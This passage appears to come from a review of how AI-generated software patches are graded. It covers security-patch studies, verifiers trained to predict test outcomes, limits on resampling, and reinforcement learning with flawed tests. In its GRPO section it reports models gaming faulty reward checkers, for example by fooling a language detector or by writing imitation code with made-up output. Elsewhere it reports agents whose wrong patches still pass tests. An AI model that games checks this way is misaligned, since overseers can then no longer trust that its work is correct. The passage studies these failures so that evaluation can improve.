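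An earlier study, which shares two authors with this one, offers some support for the tests. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran three patching systems on 209 vulnerabilities. (Zheng Yu led this study, not the Boxi Yu of UTBoost and SWE-ABS.) Over 40% of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests failed the developers' new ones. Of the patches that also passed the new tests, over 70% were equivalent to the developers' fix, and the rest had problems such as needless complexity. Passing these tests is therefore fairly good evidence that a patch is correct, but it is less clear what a failure means.

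A failed test doesn't always mean that the flaw is still there. Both papers use an example from PHP, whose `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints. A faulty check sent some calls that mixed a number with text to code written for two pieces of text, which made PHP crash. The developers corrected the check, so that `range(9.9, '0')` treats the `'0'` as a number and returns 9.9, 8.9 and so on down to 0.9. An AI-generated patch left the faulty check alone and made the later code raise an error if either input wasn't text. It stops the crash but breaks a call that PHP is supposed to handle, and only the developers' new test detects the difference.

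Le and colleagues also gave the agent the input that triggers the crash. For the 62 Go bugs, this input is a short program that calls the faulty code. With it, the number of crashes Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of bugs on which it passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests rose from about 40% to 49%. Each condition was run only once, so the small gain on the developers' tests could be chance, but the input clearly helped the model stop crashes much more than it helped it fix the bugs.

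The exact percentages may not hold for other projects, because these bugs come from projects that are easy to build and whose developers write tests for their fixes. Three of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) would miss the problem altogether, because they judge a patch only by whether one input still triggers the error.

### The 1Password study

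Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the security software company 1Password, set a stricter standard in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour.

The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in software including Linux and Google Chrome. All six required changes in several parts of the code, and all had become public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the fixes. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with an automatic check, and free exploration. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which differed in how much information they gave and how accurate it was. Running each combination 20 times produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded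 400 because the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

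More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked access to a dangerous operation but left the operation in the code. For a flaw in Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, both models often filtered the user's input when they should have replaced the unsafe component that processed it.

The 26% average is weak evidence about security patching in general, because the thousands of patches covered only six vulnerabilities, all of them hard, and the success rate varied considerably among them. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, since the models succeeded 31% of the time with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. The study had no comparison group of human programmers.

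*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a critical review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The review found that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Both Wheeler and the review point out that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. The 86% and the 26% don't cover exactly the same patches, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the test.

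The grading is also unreliable. Each of the two models graded its own patches and the other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that, by the paper's own account, these grades matched the authors' manual review only 65.9% of the time.

The official fix for the Linux vulnerability, which served as the reference, contained an error that the Linux developers corrected one commit later. The same error appeared in 248 of the models' 783 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24 of those. Some patches in the 26% are therefore probably wrong, but the misleading prompts pushed the figure down, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the models can do.

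1Password has a commercial interest in the result, and its research page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, shows the study's figures alongside promotions for its products. Some critics have an interest too. The paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project that Trail of Bits partnered on. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, faults the paper for overlooking earlier research, and notes that she and all three of its authors used to work for Trail of Bits.

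### Stricter grading and what it misses

PatchBench, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, tests both whether the flaw is gone and whether the program still works. Its 213 tasks are C and C++ vulnerabilities whose original fix lay outside the crash stack. To find more crashing inputs, it uses fuzzing, which automatically generates many inputs and runs the program on them. One ten-minute run stays close to the path of the original input and finds a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability. Another explores more freely and finds a median of 4.

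A patch has to stop the crash for all of these. PatchBench then runs the patched program on harmless inputs, where it must cause no new memory errors and must produce the same output as a reference fix. It must also pass the project's unit tests. The table converts the published percentages for three of the 11 agents into numbers of patches:

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Failed on a related crashing input | Stopped all the crashes but failed a check of normal behaviour | Passed everything |
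|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 33 | 48 | 126 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 | 47 | 40 | 121 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 | 36 | 36 | 94 |

Across the 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash and 45.3% passed every check. These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary vulnerabilities, because the selection favours flaws that a patch at the crash site won't fix. But testing with extra crashing inputs is not enough to catch all the bad patches. Without the checks of normal behaviour, 48 of Codex's 81 bad patches would have counted as correct.

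Another of the 11 agents, Buttercup, had to fix a memory error in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic. It deleted the whole block of code that extracted some information from encrypted connections. No crashing input can show that such a patch is wrong, because the dangerous code no longer runs.

Comparing outputs with a reference fix could reject correct patches that behave differently, as happened with PatchDiff and probably with SWE-ABS. To check for this, Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison, and judged that none had fixed the vulnerability. That is reassuring, although they were evaluating their own benchmark. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) had earlier combined fuzzing with a comparison of the program's internal state after each function, but Shen and colleagues object that two correct programs can reach the same result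 through different internal states.

The comparison also needs a correct fix, which nobody has for a newly discovered vulnerability. A developer could compare the patched program with the unpatched one instead, but a correct patch may change behaviour on purpose. In mruby, for example, a correct fix changes the results of some calls that never crashed.

Fuzzing can't try every path through a program, so some bad patches pass all these checks. Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's patches, or about nine of 126, left part of the cause in place. So did 6.8% of those by Atlantis, a system built for a US government competition in automated security repair.

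Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them and to keep experts as the final reviewers. Expert review can catch a misplaced fix that no test input reveals, but it takes a lot of effort. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a security patch takes at least as much understanding as writing one. Experts also make mistakes, as the first official Linux fix shows. While building PatchBench, Shen and colleagues had to discard tasks because the developers' own security patches had not removed the cause of the flaw.

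## Verifiers trained to predict test outcomes

Someone who asks an agent to fix a new bug usually has no hidden tests to run on the result. They can instead have the agent try several times and use a second model, called a verifier, to choose the most promising attempt. The verifier scores each attempt by reading the patch or the whole record of how the agent produced it. Many verifiers are trained on past attempts, each labelled by whether it passed its hidden tests. They therefore learn to predict which patches will pass, and some patches that pass are wrong. Whether this leads them to choose worse patches depends on what kinds of errors the labels contain.

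### How a verifier learns from test results

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, described an early verifier of this kind. Their SWE-Gym collection has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which is in SWE-bench. They extracted the tasks with SWE-bench's own script. They trained the verifier in four steps:

1. They had agents attempt the tasks and ran the hidden tests on each patch.
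2. They took 1,318 attempts that had passed and the same number that had failed.
3. They trained a Qwen model to read the issue, the agent's actions and the patch, and to answer YES if the attempt had passed and NO if it had failed.
4. To score a new attempt, they divided the probability that the model gives to YES by the combined probability of YES and NO.

On SWE-bench Verified, their agent solved 20.6% of the tasks with one attempt each. When it made 16 attempts per task and the verifier chose one, the solve rate rose to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts passed on 42.8% of the tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the gain that perfect selection would have given.

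Later verifiers use the same labels. *SWE-RM* (2025) follows the YES-or-NO recipe with attempts from SWE-Gym and three other collections. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) used a pool of 258,000 attempts at 51,000 issues to train a verifier that also explains its answers. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 compared a passing attempt with a failing one at the same issue and described why each had passed or failed. The verifier learned from 10,390 attempts with such explanations. In the second stage, it judged the remaining training attempts by itself. It received a reward of +1 for each answer that agreed with the test results, which Hu and Chong call the ground truth, and −1 for each that did not.

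They then scored the verifier on 43,445 attempts at issues it had not seen, again using test results as the right answers. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison:

| | Passing attempts recognised | Failing attempts recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 85% | 0.3% | 57% |
| After the first stage | 67% | 62% | 66% |
| After the second stage | 85% | 64% | 78% |
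| Always answering YES | 100% | 0% | 66% |

About two thirds of the attempts had passed, so a verifier that accepted every attempt would be about 66% accurate. The final accuracy of 78% is better than that, but the verifier still accepts more than a third of the attempts that failed their tests.

If a wrong patch passed its tests, both stages train the verifier to accept it. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 has to explain the patch as if it were correct, and the verifier learns from that explanation. In the second, the verifier loses a point for rejecting the patch.

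*Dockerless* (2026) describes a filter with a similar side effect. A teacher model explores the project and judges each patch, and the verifier is trained only on judgements that match the test result. This removes many of the teacher's mistakes, but also every case in which the teacher correctly recognised a false pass or a false fail.

### What the score measures

Consider a group of patches that look alike to a verifier. A patch in the group is correct with probability *p*. The tests accept a wrong patch with probability *a* and reject a correct one with probability *b*. A patch can pass by being correct and avoiding a false fail, or by being wrong and getting a false pass:

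P(pass) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

A verifier that learns perfectly from test results will give the group this score, not *p*.

The difference may be harmless. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.1 for every kind of patch. A patch that is certainly wrong then scores 0.1, and one that is certainly correct scores 0.9. The scores are off, but they still rise with *p*, so the verifier puts the patches in the right order. This works for any constant *a* and *b* that add up to less than 1. (Training on equal numbers of passes and failures, as Pan and colleagues did, also shifts the scores without changing the order.)

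Experiments that add random errors to test results come close to this case. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, mostly adds false passes and false fails at equal rates. The paper notes that its controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

Real tests have such blind spots. The value of *a* is close to zero for patches that still crash on the example in the issue, but it may be high for patches that fix only that example. Similarly, *b* will be higher for correct patches that use an unexpected function name or error message. The numbers below are invented to show what can happen:

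| Kind of patch | Correct (*p*) | Wrong patches accepted (*a*) | Correct patches rejected (*b*) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough fix in the usual style | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Shallow fix | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Thorough fix with unexpected names | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The verifier ranks the shallow fix first and the fix with unexpected names last, the reverse of the correct order. Wu and colleagues warn of the second problem, noting that overly strict tests can reward resemblance to a reference solution the agent never saw.

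The shallow fix overtakes the thorough one in the usual style once the tests accept more than about 37% of wrong shallow patches, which is a plausible rate. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated that 97 of the 877 passing patches in their PatchDiff study were wrong, and another 623 attempts had failed. If all the failed patches were also wrong, the tests accepted 97 of 720 wrong patches, or 13%. Counting the patches that the SWE-ABS tests rejected as the wrong ones gives 36%, although Yu and colleagues probably counted some correct patches as wrong. Both figures are averages over all wrong patches, so the rate for shallow ones is probably higher.

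Some differences in *a* are harmless. A verifier that chooses among attempts at one issue only has to rank them, and if a task's weak tests help all its wrong patches equally, the ranking stays the same. Differences between kinds of patch can do harm, because the verifier can learn that a certain kind tends to pass.

A verifier may judge some patches better than the tests it was trained to predict, if false passes mostly come from quirks of individual test files. The verifier never sees the hidden tests, so it can't learn those quirks, and the false passes would look like noise across thousands of tasks. SWE-Critix rejected 4,242 attempts that had passed, and some of these could be false passes that the verifier correctly identified. Hu and Chong plan to study the cases where their verifier and the tests disagree, which would help to settle whether any were.

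### Why a higher solve rate can hide worse choices

Suppose that half of an agent's attempts are thorough fixes in the usual style and half are shallow ones, with the rates given in the table above. The verifier knows exactly how often each kind passes, so it chooses a shallow fix whenever there is one:

| Attempts per task | Chosen patch passes | Chosen patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 50.0% |
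| 2 | 64.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 65.5% | 41.3% |
| 8 | 66.0% | 40.1% |

With each extra attempt, the solve rate rises but the chosen patches get worse. A researcher who grades those patches only by hidden tests would miss the decline.

Pan and colleagues graded their verifier this way. They trained it on SWE-Gym's projects and tested it on SWE-bench's, so it could not have learned which cases SWE-bench's tests leave out. But both sets of tests come from developers' pull requests, so if shallow patches pass too easily in one, they probably do in the other. The rise in solve rate from 20.6% to 32.0% is large, and much of it is surely real, since most patches that fail hidden tests are wrong, but the solve rate can't show how much.

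A verifier trained without test results can still be evaluated with them. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on scores from GPT-5.6 to compare an agent's possible next actions as the agent works. The verifier raised MiniMax-M2.7's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 75.47% to 77.20%, or about nine more tasks. If 11% of the passing patches were wrong, as Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for older agents, about 42 of the roughly 386 tasks counted as solved would be false passes. Some of the nine-task gain could therefore come from additional false passes.

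This kind of grading also counts a verifier as wrong when it correctly rejects a faulty patch that passed the tests. If 11% of the passing attempts in SWE-Critix's test set were wrong, about 3,200 attempts would be false passes. A perfect judge of correctness would reject them all, so its measured accuracy would be at most 93%.

### The limit on trying again

Some systems do not rank a fixed number of attempts but keep generating new ones until the verifier accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), showed that this method has a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. On any one task, the accepted patch is correct with probability

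P(correct | pass) = (1 − b)p / (a + (1 − a − b)p)

and the number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it likelier that some patch will pass, but they don't make a passing patch any likelier to be correct.

A pass is also weaker evidence on a hard task. Suppose that the tests accept 20% of wrong patches and never reject a correct one:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
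| An attempt is correct | 90% | 10% |
| An attempt passes | 92% | 28% |
| An attempt that passes is correct | 98% | 36% |

On the hard task there are nine wrong attempts for each correct one, so even a modest rate of false passes produces more wrong passes than correct ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, an agent that makes one attempt at each task passes 60% of them, 50% correctly and 10% wrongly. If it keeps trying until it passes, it passes every task, 67% correctly and 33% wrongly. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user is better off with one attempt, because the correct share then exceeds the wrong share by 40 percentage points instead of 34.

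Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of small Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with the larger EvalPlus test sets. Weaker models produced false passes more often than stronger ones. Several of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because the share of their passing solutions that were correct was lower than the share of GPT-4o's single attempts that were correct. When the harm of a wrong solution was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

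These results come from short functions written by models from 2024 and earlier, and the effect came mainly from the tasks with the weakest tests. Some of the "wrong" solutions differed from the reference only in cases that the task left open, such as how to treat an empty list. The size of the effect on coding agents depends on these details, though the formula does not. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have seen no gap if they had used the original tests both to accept solutions and to grade them.

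False fails are usually less harmful here. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* that false fails only deprive an agent of credit, while false passes limit the accuracy of resampling. Of the 28 defects they logged in their own benchmark's hidden grading programs, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. Their claim about false fails holds if there are no false passes, since an agent can then keep trying until a correct patch passes. If both errors occur, false fails also lower the maximum accuracy of resampling. On the hard task above, if the tests also rejected half of the correct patches, only 22% of the patches that passed would be correct, down from 36%.

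The same arithmetic applies to a trained verifier that accepts any patch above a certain score, with the verifier's error rates replacing those of the tests. If it learned from test results, it may accept many of the wrong patches that tests accept, so running the tests as well would catch fewer of its mistakes than if its errors were unrelated to theirs.

### Verifiers compared with other standards

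A better check would compare a verifier's scores with something other than hidden tests. Xingyao Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using records of real developers working with an agent. (This is not the Wang of the PatchDiff study.) For 1,547 pieces of work, they knew whether the project had merged the pull request. For 1,083 of these, they also knew the code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final change.

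One verifier was trained only on test results from SWE-Gym. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for code survival, where guessing gives 0.5. The best verifier that had also learned from real outcomes reached 0.69 on code survival.

The paper presents this as confirmation that passing tests and succeeding in practice are different things. They may well be, but this result is weak evidence of it, because the verifier was also bad at predicting test results. It chose among eight attempts at each of 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all of which had both passing and failing attempts. Its choices passed 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choices.

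The verifier's failures suggest that verifiers can learn superficial cues. Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The verifier beat random choice by 3.9 points when it chose among four Sonnet attempts, but did 8.8 points worse than random when it chose among four Opus attempts. It may have learned what successful work by certain models looks like.

A verifier with more varied training did much better. It was trained to predict both code survival and 24 features that OpenAI's o3 had labelled in the agent's and the user's behaviour, such as insufficient testing or a request to undo the work. Its choices passed 73.8% of the time. This score also comes from hidden tests, so it can't show whether the verifier chose fewer false passes.

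Other verifiers use no pass-or-fail labels. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project and wrote a rubric, a checklist of what a good fix should do, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then checked each patch against the rubric without running the patch. A patch's score was the total weight of the items it met divided by the weight of all items. Using these scores to choose among 16 attempts by a Qwen model gave a solve rate of 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.6% for choosing at random and 51.4% for always choosing a correct attempt when there was one.

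Some patches passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In a sample of 100 tasks, 54% of the rubric items that these patches failed identified a substantive problem, most often a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. The other 46% were unhelpful, for example because they required one particular way of fixing the bug.

Rubrics can apparently reveal some of the faults that hidden tests miss, but the 54% is a share of rubric items, so it doesn't show how many patches were wrong. GPT-5, which had done the original grading, also decided which items were useful, and neither a person nor a new test confirmed its decisions. If many of the flagged faults are real, though, the usual evaluation understates how well rubrics judge correctness. Rubric scores predict test results with an AUC of 0.886, and correctly giving a low score to a faulty patch that passed the tests lowers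 that figure.

Human labels avoid this problem but are scarce. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an LLM judge that uses a checklist refined by experts once for each bug. Its agreement with human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 on 115 patches, and 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the raters were unanimous. On the rest, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the raters were wrong.

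In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), researchers tuned a judge's instructions to engineers' preferences. The judge rejected 83 patches, 72 of which the engineers also considered unacceptable. Losing the other 11 may be tolerable, since the researchers wanted the judge to filter out bad patches before they took up anyone's time.

Neither of these judges was trained on test results, and neither study compared its judge with a verifier that was. The studies show that researchers can evaluate a verifier against human verdicts, but not how much training on pass-or-fail labels distorts a verifier's judgments.

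### Strong models as untrained judges

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten recent models whether patches were correct, without training them as verifiers. The models were right 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, even though recent models write much better code than those of 2024.

The test is part of BOBA-Bench, which measures how agents perform when nobody checks their work. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. It never learns whether its work passed the hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, meaning that the final code passed every hidden test in the chain. A request was about twice as likely to fail if the code already contained a mistake.

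To see whether a second agent could catch such mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 failed implementations by each of the ten models. They paired each one with an implementation of the same request by the same model that had passed. Every model then judged all 2,180 implementations, one at a time, without knowing who had written them. The table shows five of the ten:

| Reviewer | Failed code accepted | Passing code rejected | Right overall | Pairs judged correctly |
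|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 58% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 54% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 52% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 52% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 51% | 8.6% |

The Claude models accepted nearly everything, while GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of both the passing and the failed code. The reviewers wrote and ran their own tests in at least 94% of cases, but this hardly changed the results. They were also more likely to accept failed code they had written themselves. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own failed code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' failed code. A developer who uses the same model to write and check patches will therefore miss more mistakes.

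The labels are hidden-test results, so the 53% measures agreement with the tests rather than correctness. Errors in the tests are unlikely to explain a figure that low. If one label in five were wrong, a perfect judge would still agree with 80% of them. Correct patches should also fail the tests less often than they do with GitHub issues, because language models wrote the instructions from the hidden tests and had to name everything the tests call.

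The choice of code matters more. The author of each failed implementation had decided that the work was finished, so most of the mistakes are ones that agents tend to overlook. A reviewer would do better on a mixture that included obvious failures. This may be one reason SWE-Critix looks so much stronger. It recognised 85% of passing and 64% of failing attempts, an average of 75%, but it judged ordinary attempts by a single agent and could read how the agent had worked. It was also trained on more than 100,000 test results, which may have taught it to recognise correct code, code that tests accept, or both.

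Model-written tests are not a dependable substitute either. In a smaller experiment, four models wrote tests from the instructions alone. Depending on the model, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites. The suites caught 13% to 84% of the wrong implementations, though these came from at most 20 projects per model.

Cuadron and Gupta found that an outside check helped. When they told an agent only that a request had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. About 98% of the repairs prompted by false alarms left the code passing. However, the warnings came from the same hidden tests that graded the final code. As with Stroebl and colleagues' resampling, some of the gain could come from wrong patches that changed just enough to pass.

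### A comparison that nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared a verifier trained on the original test results with one retrained on corrected labels. Such a study would label the same attempts twice, once using the original tests and once using corrected tests, and train the same model on each set of labels. It would then score both versions on patches judged by people who know the projects.

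A simpler experiment would need no training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers 484 confirmed false passes from SWE-Gym tasks as a benchmark for verifiers. Researchers could pair each one with a correct patch for the same task and ask an existing verifier to choose between them. If the verifier chose the false pass more than half the time, its ranking would be reversed for patches of that kind. All 484 broke behaviour that had worked before, so researchers would need a second set of patches to test for a bias towards incomplete fixes.

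## Agents trained with hidden tests as the reward

Training an agent on wrong test results can change the patches it writes, whereas a verifier trained on them misjudges patches already written. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the tests in SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues' collection of training tasks, reject correct fixes or accept wrong patches, and trained agents on different versions of the collection. Replacing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes raised the agents' scores on other benchmarks by two to three points. Adding tests that catch some wrong patches made no detectable difference to those scores, but the scores could not show whether the agents wrote fewer wrong patches.

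### How GRPO learns from test results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the most. Researchers call the model in training the policy. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). On software tasks, it works in four steps:

1. The policy attempts the same task several times, often eight. These attempts form a group.
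2. The training software runs the hidden tests on each patch. A patch that passes earns a reward of 1, and a patch that fails earns 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage. Standard GRPO also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Zhang and colleagues used a variant that skips this division.
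4. The software adjusts the policy so that the steps in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task. This happened in 38% of the groups of attempts when Zhang and colleagues trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks.

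A test error changes the advantages of the whole group. Suppose that three of eight patches are correct:

| Patch | Tests make no error | Tests accept one wrong patch | Tests reject one correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | +0.625 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Correct, fails (false fail) | | | −0.25 |
| Wrong, passes (false pass) | | +0.5 | |
| Wrong, fails | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

When an incorrect patch passes the hidden tests, training reinforces it as much as a correct patch, and reinforces the correct patches less than it otherwise would. When a correct patch fails the tests, training discourages it and more strongly reinforces the correct patches that passed, so the policy learns to prefer whatever detail made them pass.

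These errors push the policy in the wrong direction only if the rewards within a group of attempts differ. If a test rejects every correct patch, all eight attempts usually earn 0, in which case the group only wastes computing time.

### Random errors and learnable errors

GRPO can tolerate many errors if they are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled tests that accept a wrong answer with probability *a* and reject a correct one with probability *b*. On average, the advantage of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by

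J / σ, where J = 1 − a − b

and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is also the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If J is positive, the policy improves. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, errors mainly slow learning down without changing where it ends. Their argument assumes that the policy sometimes produces a correct answer, because GRPO can't reinforce something that never occurs.

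They tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. The model solved about 12.8% of separate validation problems before training:

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
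| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction. The experiment doesn't show that all the runs with a positive J would end at the same level, because training stopped after two passes through the problems and the scores were still up to six points apart.

False passes did more harm than false fails at the same J. The formula explains why, since at the model's starting accuracy J / σ is about 1.6 with only false fails and 0.7 with only false passes. Random passes spread the rewards out, which makes correct answers stand out less. The paper instead cites its formula for the end of training, but that formula predicts faster progress when the tests never reject a correct answer, which is the opposite of the result.

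Even when errors are random, J does not fully predict how training will turn out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points with 40% flipped.

Real test errors are not random, because a weak test accepts the same wrong patch every time. A policy may therefore learn to produce patches that exploit the weakness. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They gave the answer checker one consistent fault at a time:

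| Fault in the checker | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | It dropped the format and then learned almost as well as with a perfect checker |
| Rejects every answer in English | It learned later, after one model had switched to Chinese and another had found a way to fool the language detector |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | It stopped improving too early |
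| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | It stopped improving too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | It collapsed and got almost nothing right |

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviors. A policy that began its answers with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while one that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depends on how common the rewarded behavior is at the start and on whether answers with that behavior are correct more often than answers without it.

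The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the policy. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy. Using a perfect checker in one step out of ten was usually enough to prevent an early plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step.

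### Checking SWE-Gym's tests by running other fixes

As with SWE-bench, SWE-Gym's creators had run each task's tests only on the original code and the gold patch. To look for false fails, Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check, for instance that a function returns a certain value. The audit had four steps:

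1. Each model marks the assertions that might reject a correct patch.
2. For a marked assertion, each model writes a "witness", a fix that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the detail that the assertion checks.
3. The models run the tests on their witnesses. If the tests reject one that its author considers a reasonable reading of the issue, the task counts as flawed.
4. If the models disagree or are unsure, they review each other's witnesses and debate the case. This happened on 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

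The models judged 2,001 tasks and decided that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected such a fix. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. Unstated function names or inputs, exact wording and arbitrary design choices were each a factor in about a fifth. In dvc-3490, for example, a test relies on a private method and a private setting that aren't mentioned in the issue.

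Running a witness proves that the tests reject it, but a model still has to judge whether it does what the issue asks. In most cases, each model judged only its own witnesses. The 55% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how many correct patches the tests reject in practice.

For false passes, the two models judged 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on audited tasks. They saw neither the tests nor the gold patch. A patch counted as a false pass only if both models called it wrong and a script confirmed this by giving the same output on the original code and the gold patch but a different output on the patch in question:

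| Verdict | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|
| Both models call it wrong, and a script confirms it | 26.1% |
| Both models call it wrong, but no script confirms it | 9.3% |
| The models disagree or are unsure | 28.0% |
| Both models call it correct | 36.6% |

The second and third rows make up the 37.3% that the study calls undetermined. The rule is strict because it can confirm only that a patch broke something that used to work. In pandas-50796, a task from a data-analysis library, a script showed that a patch that passed every original test ignored the existing `into=` setting. This kind of script can't expose a patch's failure to fix part of the reported bug, because the original code and the gold patch also differ on that part.

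Two of the authors checked 105 of the verdicts without knowing what the models had decided:

| What they checked | Items | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Marked assertions in tasks that the base model never solved | 8 | Both found that all 8 require something the agent can't know |
| Marked assertions in tasks that it sometimes solved | 37 | Both found this for 25 |
| Assertions that neither model had marked | 30 | One found this for 3, the other for 1 |
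| False passes | 15 | One called 10 wrong, the other 12 |
| Patches that both models had called correct | 15 | Each called 1 wrong |

The verdicts look reliable for tasks that the base model never solves. They look less reliable for the other tasks, where at least one person disagreed with about a third of the verdicts, so the 55% is probably somewhat too high. A similar correction would lower the confirmed false passes from 26% to between 17% and 21%, but 15 patches is a very small sample, and incomplete fixes would raise the true figure again.

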